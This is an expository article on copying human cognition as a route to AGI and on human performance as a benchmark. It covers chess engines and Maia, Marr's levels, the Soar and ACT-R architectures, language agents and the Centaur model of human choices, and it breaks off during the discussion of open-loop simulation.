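# Copying Human Cognition as a Route to Artificial General Intelligence, and Human Performance as a Yardstick

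## Human-like and human-level: the terms and the background

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means an AI system that can handle a very wide range of cognitive tasks. Definitions differ on whether human ability is the standard. Humans have had two roles in AI research since the 1950s. Some researchers try to reproduce the human mind's inner workings or its outward behaviour. Many more use human performance as a yardstick, giving people and machines the same test and comparing the results.

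The phrase "as intelligent as a person" combines two questions, whether a system thinks as people do and whether it performs as well as they do. Subasioglu and Subasioglu (2025), in *From Mimicry to True Intelligence (TI)*, call a system human-like if it works by processes comparable to those of human thought, and human-level if it does as well as people do, by whatever means. They describe these properties as "logically independent", meaning that a system can have either one without the other. They favor human-like systems because they think a definition based only on performance gives engineers no guidance about what to build. Readers who care only about results can reject that argument, but they still need the distinction.

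### Each without the other

Chess programs are far beyond human level but do not play the way people do. The Stockfish team, which maintains a free chess engine (a program that chooses moves), states that version 18 is stronger than any human even on old or cheap hardware. On the fastest machines it can search over 500 million positions a second. The Dutch psychologist Adriaan de Groot found that even grandmasters seldom look at more than 100 continuations before choosing a move. Campitelli and Gobet, whose work *Measuring Chess Experts' Single-Use Sequence Knowledge* reviews, gave players very complex positions and recorded much more search, sometimes ten times as much as earlier studies had. Even ten times de Groot's figure is only 1,000 continuations per move, still far less search than the engine does in a second.

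Limiting how far ahead a chess engine can search is the standard way to make it beatable, but it did not make Stockfish play like a weaker human player. *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* (McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg, 2020) tested whether a weakened engine would play more like a person by comparing 15 versions of Stockfish limited this way with moves people had made in online games. These versions chose the human move between 33% and 41% of the time. Every version matched strong players better than weak ones, and the version with the deepest search predicted human moves best.

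Models of human memory illustrate the opposite case. In 1968 Richard Atkinson and Richard Shiffrin proposed one in which rehearsal moves items into long-term memory. A program that follows such a theory faithfully will lose items it does not rehearse, much as a person forgets a telephone number. An ordinary text file is useless as a model of human memory because it stores a list of a hundred words without error. *Playing Dumb* (2026) describes a similar system for chess, Maia-2, a network whose objective is to match human play at a chosen skill level, including the mistakes. At the lowest level, a brilliant move that a beginner would overlook counts as a failure. Matching a beginner's moves does not, however, show that the network chooses them the way a beginner does.

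### Benchmarks, baselines and parity

Claims about human-level performance usually rest on a benchmark, which is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. A human baseline is the measured performance of a stated group of people on the same test. The choice of group matters because first-year students and practising specialists will usually set different baselines. A system reaches human parity when its measured performance equals a human baseline, so parity is always relative to a particular group of people and a particular test.

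McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg note that a person and a machine with similar accuracy may still decide quite differently on the cases where they disagree. For example, if each classifies 90 of 100 images correctly but their errors fall on different images, they disagree on 20. Replacing one with the other would leave the score unchanged but produce different mistakes.

Subasioglu and Subasioglu also point out that a benchmark score depends on both a system's capacity and its exposure to the material. A system may score low only because the subject was missing from its training data, or high only because the test questions were in it. They regard this as a flaw in every such measurement, but their argument doesn't support so broad a claim, because an examiner can write new questions after training has ended. The worry is still serious for tests that have circulated on the internet for years.

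### Marr's three levels

Whether a system "thinks as people do" depends on how detailed the comparison is. In *Vision* (1982), the neuroscientist David Marr distinguished three levels at which one has to understand any machine that processes information, using a supermarket cash register as his example.

The top level is the computational level, which describes what the machine computes and why that is the right thing to compute. A cash register, for example, adds because addition fits what shoppers expect of a bill. Buying nothing should cost nothing, and the order in which goods reach the cashier should not change the total. The total should also be the same whether a customer pays for everything at once or in two piles, and returning an item should cancel its price. Together, these conditions define addition, whatever numerals or mechanism the machine uses.

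The middle level is representation and algorithm. The register needs a way of writing numbers and a procedure for turning prices into a total. The choice of representation strongly affects how easy this is. With Arabic numerals, the register can add the rightmost digits first and carry, but Roman numerals would make the same job much harder. The bottom level is the physical medium, such as gears, transistors or nerve cells. Marr observed that a child who adds from right to left and carries may be following the same procedure as the cash register in completely different hardware. The levels constrain one another only loosely, so there are many options at each.

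A system can therefore copy a person at one level and differ at the others. An exact copy at the lowest level would reproduce neurons and their connections, and would presumably reproduce the procedure too, even if nobody understood it. A copy at the middle level would reproduce the steps without the brain's hardware. This sense of "human-like" matters most for AGI because it is the one a digital computer could satisfy.

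Copying people at the top level can mean taking on the task that people face or reproducing the answers they give. The cash register example doesn't show this ambiguity, because everyone wants the same total from a cash register. It appears in chess, where, as McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg point out, one can ask which move a player should make or which move a person will make. Stockfish and Maia-2 both take a position and return a move, but Stockfish looks for the best move, while Maia-2 predicts the move a person would make. The Turing test, in which a machine tries to pass for a person in conversation, is an example of reproducing people's answers.

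Many procedures can give the same answers, so correct answers alone don't show which procedure a mind uses. Marr advised looking at failures, because different algorithms tend to fail in very different ways when pushed to their limits. He had applied this to an algorithm he wrote with Tomaso Poggio for matching the images from the two eyes. Measurements of human perception convinced them that the brain does not use it, and their second algorithm for the same computation fitted the evidence better. Errors therefore count for more than successes in judging whether a system is human-like. A clear mismatch in errors is good evidence of a different procedure, but several procedures remain possible when the errors match.

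The Logic Theorist, a program that proved theorems in elementary logic, was an early attempt to work at the middle level. In *Elements of a Theory of Human Problem Solving*, Newell, Shaw and Simon (1958) stated that they were comparing processes, not computers with brains or relays with synapses. The program tried promising routes to a proof instead of checking every possibility, and it proved 38 of the 52 theorems it was given from Whitehead and Russell's *Principia Mathematica*. Its reliance on what it had already proved is more relevant to the comparison with people, because students of logic rely on earlier results in much the same way. With all the earlier theorems in memory, the program proved one of the later ones in about ten seconds. With none of them it failed, but when the researchers restored a single earlier theorem as a hint, it succeeded in fifteen minutes.

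Newell and colleagues knew the standard objection that similar results do not prove similar processes. They answered that nobody had specified another mechanism that could do the job, apart from an exhaustive search that would take hundreds or even thousands of years. That answer holds only until someone specifies another workable mechanism. They also conceded that they had written the program to prove theorems, without fitting it to data from human subjects, so there was no reason to think many of its details matched human thinking.

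### From simulated reasoning to human text

Both approaches are as old as the field. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, acknowledged the aim of imitating human thought, but the chess machine he proposed would search exhaustively, in what *Computers and chess masters* calls a "decidedly non-human" way. Allen Newell and Herbert Simon instead wrote programs to simulate human problem solving. *The Research of Allen Newell* (Laird and Rosenbloom, 1992) traces Newell's path from the Logic Theorist through the General Problem Solver to Soar, a cognitive architecture, which is a fixed framework of memories and processes meant to support all of thought. John McCarthy, another founder of AI, wanted to capture the essence of reasoning whether or not people reason that way. IBM's Deep Blue used search and computing power to beat the world chess champion in 1997, and DeepMind's AlphaZero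 later reached superhuman play by learning from games against itself. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots, came from another strategy, which *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (Ku, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) summarises as starting with generic neural networks and increasing their size and their training data. Their developers did not design a human thought process into them, but people wrote the text they were trained on.

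### How developers make present models

A language model is a network with billions of adjustable numbers, called weights. Training changes the weights, usually in three steps that differ in how much they copy people.

The first is pretraining. Developers collect an enormous body of text, most of it by human writers, and cut it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model receives a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every token that might come next. If it gave probability *p* to the token the writer used, the penalty is −log *p*, which is zero when *p* is 1 and grows without limit as *p* approaches zero. After each batch of text, an automatic procedure adjusts the model's weights slightly to reduce the penalty. This is imitation learning on a vast scale. The penalty has no separate term for truth or good reasoning, so the model is trained to reproduce common mistakes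 in the text as well as correct proofs.

Fine-tuning continues the training on a much smaller and more carefully chosen set of examples. In its basic form, the examples are requests paired with good answers, and the model learns to predict those answers by the same rule as before. When people wrote the answers, the model is still copying people, but a selected group who were trying to answer well. Developers also use answers from other models, in which case the model copies people indirectly.

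In reinforcement learning, a model produces attempts, each attempt receives a score, and training makes the high-scoring kinds of attempt more likely. If the score comes from people who compare answers and say which they prefer, the model adapts to their judgement, though not to what they would have written themselves. If the score comes from measured success, such as a correct result in mathematics or a program that passes its tests, it doesn't depend on human examples, so a correct solution that no person would have thought of earns full credit. Training from measured success therefore does not copy people, although it normally starts with a model that has already learned human ways of writing and solving problems during pretraining.

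Chess allows a cleaner comparison, because researchers can keep the network much the same and change what it learns from. Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program modelled on AlphaZero, learns by playing against itself, with the result of each game as the measure of success. McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg adapted its design and trained it on human games, 12 million for each of nine skill levels, to make the first Maia. At its best, Maia predicted over 52% of human moves, against 46% for the best version of Leela. Letting Maia search ahead, which is crucial to an engine's strength, made its predictions worse.

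*Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) used a single network design both to predict human moves and to strengthen the chess engine Leela. Trained on human games, it predicted 57.1% of moves in a standard test. Trained on data from Leela's games against itself, it added over 100 points to Leela's Elo rating (the usual measure of chess strength), and versions of Leela with the new design beat Stockfish in tournaments. *Temporal Conditioning for Human Behavioral Cloning in Chess* (2026) has since reported a more accurate predictor of human moves, which also accounts for the time on the clock. In these experiments, whether a network played like a person or like an engine depended far more on its training target than on its design.

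Language models are harder to classify. Ku and colleagues report mixed results from tests of GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model. Its probability estimates broke the rules of probability theory in patterns that resemble human errors. For example, its estimates that an event would and would not happen did not reliably add up to one. Yet when researchers asked it to count the letters in a list, it was right 97% of the time if the answer was 30 and only 17% of the time if the answer was 29, presumably because 30 is more common in text. Someone who counts one letter at a time has no reason to do so much worse at 29. By Marr's test of failures, this looks like an effect of next-token prediction rather than human-like counting. GPT-4 is an old model, and the exact figures are weak evidence about current ones.

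Knowing how a network was trained does not reveal the procedure it has learned. *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability* (2024) argues that without a way to interpret the network's internal states, one can only describe its lists of numbers as its representations and the whole calculation as its algorithm. That description is true of every such network, so it cannot show whether a particular network reasons as people do.

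## Rebuilding the mechanisms of human thought

Newell and Simon's early programs began a line of research that tries to copy how people think as well as what they achieve. It produces structural models, whose inner organisation must correspond to that of the mind. A functional model only has to match a mind's inputs and outputs, as with Centaur, a language model trained to predict people's choices in psychology experiments. The best-known structural models are the cognitive architectures Soar and ACT-R, which both work at Marr's middle level, that of representations and procedures. Laird (2022) bases this choice, in *Introduction to the Soar Cognitive Architecture*, on the hypothesis that there is enough regularity above the level of neurons to capture how the mind functions. Soar is therefore written in ordinary C and C++ code, without simulated neurons.

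### One decision in Soar

Soar dates from the early 1980s, and its developers have cared more about building capable AI agents than about fitting data on people. It supplies memories and a fixed processing cycle, but it cannot solve any problem until a programmer adds knowledge for the task as if-then rules, which Soar keeps in long-term procedural memory. Working memory holds the current situation as small statements, such as "block B is on the table". The agent's possible actions, called operators, can be mental, like adding two numbers, or physical, like turning a robot.

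The manual for Soar explains the cycle with three blocks, A, B and C, side by side on a table. The goal is a tower with A on B and B on C. Each cycle starts with an input phase, which takes in new information from the senses. In this example there is no new information, because the blocks exist only in working memory. In the proposal phase, every rule whose conditions match the situation fires, and rules keep firing until there are no new matches. One rule marks any block with nothing on it as clear. Another proposes an operator for each possible move. Any of the three blocks can go onto either of the others, so there are six proposals.

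A fixed procedure then tries to select one operator using only preferences, which are labels that rules attach to operators. A preference might say that one operator is better than another or that Soar should reject it. The manual's demonstration program labels all six moves as equally acceptable, so Soar picks one at random. In a Soar tutorial based on a water-jug puzzle, deleting that label leaves Soar with several candidates and no basis for choosing among them, which is called a tie impasse.

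At an impasse, Soar creates a subgoal, a second state linked to the first. Here the subgoal is to decide which of the six moves to prefer, and Soar works on it with the same cycle of proposing and selecting. Suppose the programmer has supplied rules for simulating moves and a rule that favours any move that puts a block in its final place. C is already in place at the bottom, and moving B onto C is the only one of the six moves that puts a second block in place. The tower then takes two moves to build, rather than the four it would take starting with A onto B, because A would have to come off again. Working through the subgoal produces a preference for moving B onto C, which ends the impasse, and Soar discards the simulated states.

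Soar also saves the result through a process called chunking. It traces back through the rules that fired in the subgoal and collects the facts about the original situation on which the result depended. Those facts become the conditions of a new rule, with variables in place of B and C, and the preference becomes its action. The rule is roughly to prefer moving *x* onto *y* if *x* belongs on *y*, *y* is already in its final place, and both are clear. In the application phase, Soar moves B and updates working memory, and in the output phase it sends any commands to the outside world. On the next cycle, A belongs on B, so the new rule matches and settles the choice without a subgoal.

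Impasses also arise when no rule proposes an operator, or when no rule can carry out the operator Soar has selected. For example, a robot may select "fetch" without having a rule that performs it. In the resulting subgoal, it can select smaller operators, such as finding the object, going to it and picking it up. Soar uses this same mechanism to plan and to divide a task into parts, so it has no separate module for either.

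Soar's learning only loosely resembles the way people get faster with practice, because Soar needs to learn a rule only once. *An Analysis and Comparison of ACT-R and Soar* (Laird, 2022) reports that researchers who wanted to model human skill learning closely had to modify Soar so that it learned a rule several times before using it. Learning a rule at once is useful in an AI agent but makes Soar inaccurate as a model of human learning.

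### Memory and timing in ACT-R

The developers of ACT-R, led by the psychologist John Anderson, gave priority to modelling people. *An Integrated Theory of the Mind*, by Anderson, Bothell and colleagues, divides ACT-R into modules for jobs such as perception, movement, goals and factual memory, and associates these with distinct regions of the cortex. Each module has a buffer that holds one small bundle of facts. Its if-then rules can respond only to what is in the buffers, and only one rule fires at a time.

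ACT-R leaves very little room for intermediate results. An ACT-R model comparing six moves would have to store its findings in long-term memory and retrieve them later, whereas Soar can keep any number of them in working memory. Laird notes that Soar's approach makes complex agents easier to build and the model less likely to reproduce the limits of human short-term memory.

Fetching a fact takes time, and how long depends on the fact's activation, a number that grows with use and decays with time. Brasoveanu (2015), in *Intro to the ACT-R subsymbolic level for declarative memory*, gives the equation for its main component, the base level *B*:

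*B* = ln(*t*₁^(−*d*) + *t*₂^(−*d*) + … + *t*ₙ^(−*d*))

Here *t*₁ to *t*ₙ are the times since each past use of the fact, and *d* is the decay rate, usually 0.5, which makes each term one over the square root of *t*. Each use adds a term that shrinks over time. The full activation *A* is *B* plus a contribution from context, because items in the current goal raise the activation of facts associated with them. The retrieval time is *F*·e^(−*fA*). In *Run ACT-R Simulation*, an online tool for running models, *F* and *f* both default to 1.

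Suppose a person has used a fact four times, 4, 16, 25 and 100 seconds ago. The terms are 0.5, 0.25, 0.2 and 0.1. They add up to 1.05, and the logarithm of that sum, the activation, is about 0.05. Without help from context, retrieval takes about 0.95 seconds. If the current goal adds 0.5 to the activation, the time falls to about 0.58 seconds. If five minutes pass without another use, the sum drops to 0.22 and the activation to about −1.5. That is below the tool's default threshold of zero, so the model fails to recall the fact.

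The equation also predicts retrieval times, which experimenters can check. For a fact used only once, the retrieval time reduces to *F* multiplied by the delay raised to the power *d*. With *d* at 0.5, a delay four times as long doubles the retrieval time. Anderson, Fincham and Douglass (1999) give a function of this form, plus a constant, for people's response times. A structural model that predicts response times is much easier to refute than one that only has to solve the problem.

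That advantage depends on modellers keeping the same parameter values across experiments. *Understanding ACT-R* (2013), a tutorial by someone outside the project, complains that important parts of the theory's definition, such as the decay rate, vary from source to source without explanation. If researchers can choose a new decay rate for each experiment, a good fit is weaker evidence for the theory.

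### What the architectures share

In 2017 Laird, Christian Lebiere and Paul Rosenbloom set out what Soar, ACT-R and a third architecture, Sigma, have in common. They called this a standard model of the mind, and researchers have since renamed it the Common Model of Cognition. It has five components: perception, movement, working memory, procedural memory for skills and declarative memory for facts. Learning changes what the memories contain but not how the components connect. The system selects one internal action per cycle, and each cycle takes about 50 milliseconds in models of people. In the model, long sequences of these cycles produce all complex thought, with no additional modules for planning or language.

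Soar and ACT-R also learn skills in the same two ways. They use reward to adjust how strongly they favour an action, and they combine steps they have already taken into new rules. Numbers such as activation guide retrieval, but an agent in either architecture cannot read them and can change them only indirectly, for example by rehearsing a fact. The unit of skill is a single rule in ACT-R, but an operator made up of several rules in Soar.

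Soar took its activation mechanism from ACT-R, and some of the same people worked on more than one of the architectures, so this agreement doesn't count as independent discoveries of the same design. Better evidence comes from models that reproduce human data. One Soar model takes a test in which people see three words, such as "swiss", "cake" and "cottage", and have to find a fourth that goes with all of them (here "cheese"). Laird reports that the best version closely matched the relative difficulty people had with the problems, with an *R*² of 0.98. But the task is narrow, and the researchers had loaded the model with large collections of word associations for it.

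Laird also scored Soar on fifteen capabilities that he considers important for human-like agents. He gave it full marks on eight, including acting in real time and reasoning about the past and future, and partial marks on five, including language and learning from experience. Soar failed on the other two, which were having a sense of self and having core and commonsense knowledge. He concedes that a harsher judge would lower many of the full marks to partial, because a few demonstrations do not show that a capability extends to every task. After forty years of work on Soar, he feels that it still lacks essential elements, above all the ability to become competent without close supervision, starting from only the architecture and some innate knowledge. Rosie, a Soar agent, has learned more than 60 games and puzzles from instruction in restricted English, but makes little further progress without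 a human guide.

### The knowledge children start with

Infants seem to have some of the core knowledge that Soar lacks. In *Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People*, Lake, Ullman and colleagues (2016) made this knowledge the starting point of a different programme. They proposed a set of ingredients that they thought the neural networks of the time were missing, rather than a complete architecture.

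Two of the ingredients are present early in life. Intuitive physics includes expecting objects to be solid and to keep existing. Intuitive psychology is understanding that others have goals and beliefs. A child who watches an expert play a new video game can assume that the figure on the screen seeks rewards and avoids harm, and can work out from its movements which objects are good and which are dangerous.

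The other ingredients concern learning. Lake and colleagues argue that people learn by building causal models, which represent what causes the things they observe. A system that only recognises patterns can predict a label or a reward, but one with a causal model can also explain an event, imagine it turning out differently and plan to change it. People can build such models from little data because they assemble new concepts from parts they already know (compositionality) and because earlier tasks make later ones easier to learn (learning to learn).

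The first of two test problems, the Characters Challenge, concerned handwriting. The best networks misread only 0.2% of handwritten digits, close to human accuracy, but the standard training set contained 6,000 examples of each digit. A person can recognise an unfamiliar character after seeing one example, and can also write new examples of it, divide it into strokes, and invent new characters in the style of a few given ones. Some of the same researchers had written a program that represents a character as a sequence of pen strokes, which narrowed the gap with human ability. But it could not, for instance, compare several 7s and conclude that the crossbar is optional.

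The second problem was Frostbite, a 1983 Atari game in which the player jumps between moving ice floes to build an igloo before time runs out. Researchers at DeepMind had trained a network called DQN on 49 Atari games, and it reached human level or better on 29 of them. On Frostbite it scored less than 10% of a professional player's score, although the professional had practised for about two hours and DQN for the equivalent of 924. An improved version reached 83% of the human score with full training, and the best variant at the time reached 96%. But the improved version was at only 46% after 231 hours, and after two hours it was below 3.5%, little better than random play.

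Two of Lake's co-authors tried the game after watching two minutes of expert play on video, and both matched or beat the professional's average of 4,335 points within 15 to 20 minutes of practice. They called this an informal experiment, and two motivated researchers don't represent people in general, but the difference in practice time is too large to be explained by the choice of players. They also listed other goals that a person could adopt immediately but that DQN would have needed retraining for, such as getting the lowest possible score or beating a friend by only a little.

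A reviewer objected that the comparison was unfair because people bring years of experience to the game, while DQN starts from nothing. Lake and colleagues agreed and said this restated their own point that people never start from scratch, so a machine meant to learn like them needs comparable prior knowledge. The reply is sound, but it leaves open where that knowledge should come from. Their argument doesn't require programmers to write it in by hand. They say that an ingredient of thought that is present early matters whether it is innate or learned, and that future networks might acquire such ingredients from related tasks.

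Later results bear mostly on that question. *Agent57* (Badia, Piot and colleagues, 2020) reported a reinforcement learning system that beat the human benchmark on all 57 games in the standard Atari set, including Frostbite, but only with vastly more play than any person gets. *Mastering Atari Games with Limited Data* (Ye, Liu and colleagues, 2021) then reported a system that averaged above the human score across 26 games after about two hours of play on each. The system learned its own model of each game and used it to plan, which supports the emphasis on models, but it still scored far below humans on Frostbite.

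Language models weakened the case for building the ingredients in. OpenAI's GPT-3 (2020) could learn many simple tasks from a few examples in its prompt, with no change to its weights. This form of learning to learn came from training a generic network on a great deal of text. Lake later trained a standard network on a long series of small invented languages. He and Marco Baroni reported in *Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network* (2023) that it combined new words about as systematically as people did, at least in the ways it had been trained to. The list of ingredients drawn from child psychology may therefore have been right about what a learner needs but less useful as a guide to how to supply it.

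### Language models in an old framework

Cognitive architectures now have a new use in the design of language agents, which are programs that call a language model repeatedly and let it take actions, such as searching the web or running code. An agent's designers have to decide what the model sees at each step, what the agent stores for later and how it chooses its next action. The makers of Soar and ACT-R faced the same problems.

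*Cognitive Architectures for Language Agents* (CoALA; Sumers, Yao and colleagues, 2023) applies ideas from older cognitive architectures to agents built on language models. A CoALA agent has a working memory for the current situation and long-term memories for experiences, facts and skills. It can act on the outside world or act internally by retrieving a memory, reasoning or storing something new. A decision cycle proposes possible actions, evaluates them and selects one. This is close to Soar's cycle, except that a language model replaces many of the hand-written rules. The model can suggest a sensible action in a situation that no rule covers, but it also gives an answer when it has no good basis for one. *From Cognitive Architectures to Language Agents* (2026) describes how a tie, a conflict or a missing choice in Soar each produces a stated type of impasse, so the agent can detect that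 its knowledge has run out and in what way.

Wray, Kirk and Laird (2025) used recurring solutions, which they call cognitive design patterns, to look for gaps in agents built on language models. One gap is in how these agents reconsider their plans. In Soar, the proposal for an action disappears as soon as the conditions behind it no longer hold. If a robot proposes to roll forward because the way is clear, an obstacle automatically cancels the proposal. A simple language agent keeps its earlier plan as text in its context, even after the reason for the plan has gone. The model may detect this, but the design doesn't ensure that it will.

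Language models also lack anything like chunking. Their weights normally stay fixed during use, so an agent that has reasoned its way through a problem must do so again the next time, unless it has saved the result as a note or as code. *CogRec* (2025) describes a recommendation system that combines Soar with a language model to avoid this. Soar makes the decisions it has rules for. At an impasse it queries the language model, and chunking turns the answer into a permanent rule. Bad advice can become permanent too, because chunking preserves the steps that led to a result without checking whether the advice was true. *NL2GenSym* (2025) goes further and has language models write Soar's rules from descriptions in ordinary language.

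All this work is about how to build agents. Subasioglu and Subasioglu object that neither CoALA nor the design patterns provide criteria for judging whether a system has reached general intelligence. They propose five pillars of their own for what they call "True Intelligence".

Language agents copy only the broad structure of a mind, whereas whole-brain emulation aims to scan a brain finely enough to record its neurons and their connections, then run the result as software. This could work even if nobody understood how the brain thinks. Progress so far has come from very small brains and small pieces of larger ones. In 2024 the FlyWire consortium published the wiring of an entire adult fruit fly brain, which has about 140,000 neurons, and a simple simulation based on that wiring correctly predicted some of the neurons involved in feeding. In 2025 the MICrONS project published a map of one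 cubic millimetre of mouse visual cortex, containing roughly 200,000 cells and 500 million connections. A human brain has about 86 billion neurons. A wiring map also leaves out much of what an emulation would need, such as how strongly each connection acts and how it changes with experience. As of 2026, nobody has a working emulation of a mouse brain, and a human one remains a distant goal.

### The bitter lesson

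The best-known argument against building human-like structure into AI is Rich Sutton's short essay "The Bitter Lesson" (2019). Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, looked back over seventy years of AI and found the same pattern in chess, Go, speech recognition and vision. Researchers built their own understanding of a problem into their programs, which was satisfying and helped at first, but progress then levelled off. The breakthrough eventually came from general methods, chiefly search and learning, that kept improving as computation became cheaper.

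Soar's history partly supports him. TacAir-Soar, the largest system built in Soar, simulated military pilots in the 1990s and contains more than 8,000 rules. It could fly all the tactical missions of American fixed-wing aircraft in simulation, but its knowledge was limited to flying them. Language models acquired far broader knowledge from text, without anyone writing it out rule by rule.

Defenders of structure can answer that Sutton criticized built-in knowledge, which is different from an architecture. He recommended building in methods that can discover and capture complexity, such as search and learning, and Soar contains both. Supplying Soar with knowledge took its developers a lot of work, and hybrids such as *CogRec* now get that knowledge from a language model. General methods also contain human design, as the roboticist Rodney Brooks argued in a reply to Sutton the same year. He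 noted that convolutional networks, the standard networks for images, owe their success partly to a structure that people chose.

This defence may fail because the scaffolding around a language agent is itself a human idea of how thinking should work, and further training might teach models to manage memory and plans better without it. If so, the scaffolding would be superseded, as were the hand-built chess heuristics that Sutton had in mind. Researchers can test any given piece of scaffolding by removing it and measuring how much worse the agent does, but they need to repeat the test with each stronger model.

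The lesson is also about performance, which is not the goal of everyone who copies the mind. Lake and colleagues cite a well-known textbook remark that artificial flight succeeded once inventors stopped imitating birds, and they accept that ignoring human cognition is a reasonable way to do AI. Researchers who want to explain how people think cannot ignore it. More search makes a chess engine stronger, but it made Maia worse at predicting human moves. Advocates of cognitive emulation, a plan to make AI safer by having it reason in human-like steps, might accept a slower system that performs worse if people can follow its reasoning.

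## Training a model to predict human behaviour

A network can also learn to copy people from their behaviour alone, with no theory of how they think. Maia does this for chess moves. Binz, Akata and colleagues (2024) tried it for psychology experiments in general in *Centaur*, training a language model on millions of recorded choices. *Nature* published their revised version, *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, in 2025. They claim that the model can predict and simulate human behaviour in any experiment that can be described in words, and they present it as a step towards the unified theory of cognition that Newell called for.

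Centaur is a functional model, and even its critics mostly accept that it predicts choices well. They dispute whether it can stand in for human participants and whether it explains anything about their minds.

### Ten million choices in words

The training data, Psych-101, contain 10,681,650 choices by 60,092 people in 160 experiments. Binz and colleagues picked experiments with public data on every trial (one round of the task) and rewrote each by hand as text. Each document covers one participant's whole session, starting with the instructions and then giving what the person saw and chose on each trial, along with any feedback. Most of the experiments are about learning and decision-making, and the participants come disproportionately from rich Western countries. The format also excludes experiments that would lose too much when converted to text.

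Centaur starts from Llama 3.1 70B, a language model from Meta with about 70 billion weights. Binz and colleagues left all of these unchanged and added a small number of new ones, known as low-rank adapters. Each layer of the network multiplies its input **X** by a large grid of weights **W**. The adapter adds a second, much smaller path, so that the output **Y** becomes

**Y** = **XW** + *α***XL**₁**L**₂

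Here **L**₁ has only eight columns, **L**₂ has only eight rows, and *α* sets how much the new path counts. If **W** had 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns, it would hold a million weights, while **L**₁ and **L**₂ together would hold 16,000. Across the whole model, the new weights amount to 0.15% of the original number. Training took about five days on a single graphics processor.

The penalty was −log *p*, as in pretraining, but it applied only where the text recorded a human response. Centaur received the instructions and outcomes as input but was not trained to predict them, so training adjusted the new weights only to make people's responses more probable.

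### What the scores mean

For the main test, Binz and colleagues trained Centaur on data from 90% of the participants in each experiment and tested it on the other 10%. They measured its performance by negative log-likelihood, the average of −log *p* over all the test responses, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the choice the person made. Lower scores are better. Centaur's score of 0.44 corresponds to a typical probability of *e*^(−0.44), or about 64%. This is the geometric mean of the probabilities, so confident mistakes lower it more than they would lower an ordinary average.

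The preprint and the *Nature* version give the same scores, shown here with the typical probabilities in brackets:

| Test | Centaur | Llama without the new weights | Specialist cognitive models |
|---|---|---|---|
| New participants | 0.44 (64%) | 0.58 (56%) | 0.56 (57%) |
| Two-step task with a new story | 0.51 (60%) | 0.63 (53%) | 0.61 (54%) |
| Three options instead of two | 0.42 (66%) | 0.62 (54%) | 0.98 (38%) |
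| Logical reasoning | 1.65 (19%) | 1.92 (15%) | none |

Guessing between two options would score 0.69, or 50%, but the experiments offer different numbers of options, so the top row has no single chance level. The gain from 57% to 64% is modest for any one choice, though Centaur beat the specialist models in all but one experiment.

The specialist models are theories of particular kinds of behaviour, such as prospect theory, which describes how people weigh gambles. Binz and colleagues gave each model a single set of parameter values for all participants. Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues (2025), in *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind*, point out that this puts such models at a disadvantage, because researchers usually fit them to each person separately. Centaur, by contrast, can adapt to each participant because its input includes that person's earlier choices. Orr, Cranford and colleagues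 (2025), in *Not Even Wrong*, add that the comparison included no models built in cognitive architectures such as Soar or ACT-R. Centaur did outperform the models in the comparison, but it hasn't been tested against the strongest alternatives.

Binz and colleagues also used Centaur to predict how long people took to respond. Under Hick's law, people take longer when a choice is more uncertain, so the researchers calculated the uncertainty from Centaur's probabilities and compared it with nearly four million response times. In the preprint, this uncertainty accounted for 58% of the variation in response times, against 40% for Llama and 38% for the specialist models. The *Nature* version analyses the logarithms of the times and gives 87% for Centaur, 75% for Llama and 77% for the specialist models. Centaur predicted response times best in both analyses, but its margin over the specialist models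 was half as large in the second.

### New stories, tasks and instructions

The other rows of the table report tests of Centaur on experiments that were not in its training data. The first test uses the two-step task, in which a person chooses one of two rockets. Each rocket has a 70% chance of flying to its own planet and otherwise flies to the other one. There, the person chooses one of two aliens, who may hand over treasure. The chances of treasure drift slowly over time.

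People mix two ways of learning, model-free and model-based, and the task separates them. Suppose a rocket goes to the planet it rarely visits, and the person finds treasure there. A model-free learner repeats whatever was followed by a reward, so they will take the same rocket again. Someone using a model of the task will switch to the other rocket, because it usually goes to that planet.

Psych-101 contains the task with rockets but not a version with magic carpets, and Centaur predicted people's choices in that version too. This is a mild test, because only the story changed. The next test changed the structure, from two options to three. The specialist model did little better there than the 33% expected from guessing, but Binz and colleagues had taken its parameters from a two-option experiment, so its failure is weak evidence about the best available theory. Logical reasoning was the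 furthest from the training data, because the researchers had deliberately left all such experiments out of Psych-101. Fine-tuning still helped, though the model typically gave a low probability to people's actual answers. Centaur also did well on six further experiments, on subjects such as moral decisions and economic games.

If Centaur can simulate an experiment from its description, changing the description should change its answers. Neuroscience News describes a test in which researchers replaced the original question with the instruction "Please choose option A". A person would choose A every time, but Centaur kept choosing the answers that had been correct for the original question. With misleading instructions or none, Centaur still predicted human choices better than the specialist models did, and it beat Llama on two of four tasks. With the context removed, it beat the specialist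 models on only two of the four, so it makes some use of the text. It is also sensible for a predictor to rely on earlier choices, which are often better evidence about the next choice than the instructions are, but someone designing a new experiment needs to know how people would respond to new instructions.

Jeffrey Bowers, a cognitive scientist at the University of Bristol, and his colleagues tested Centaur on tasks that people cannot do. In a test of short-term memory, it recalled up to 256 digits, whereas people commonly manage about seven. With the right prompt, it also gave response times of one millisecond. These results count against Centaur as a model of people, but in *Centaur: A model without a theory* (2025), the group still calls Psych-101 a valuable resource for training and testing language models.

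### Predicting a person and acting like one

In the main tests, Centaur predicted one choice at a time and was then given the person's actual choice. To replace a participant, it has to generate the whole sequence of choices, with each one added to the text it predicts from. Binz and colleagues call this an open-loop simulation and regard it as a much stronger test.

Namazova and colleagues explain why good prediction does not guarantee a good simulation. If a person chooses between two slot machines 100 times and switches only once, shortly after the better machine becomes the worse one, a rule that always predicts a repeat of the last choice will be right on 98 of the 99 choices after the first. But when the same rule is used to generate the choices, it will never switch machines.

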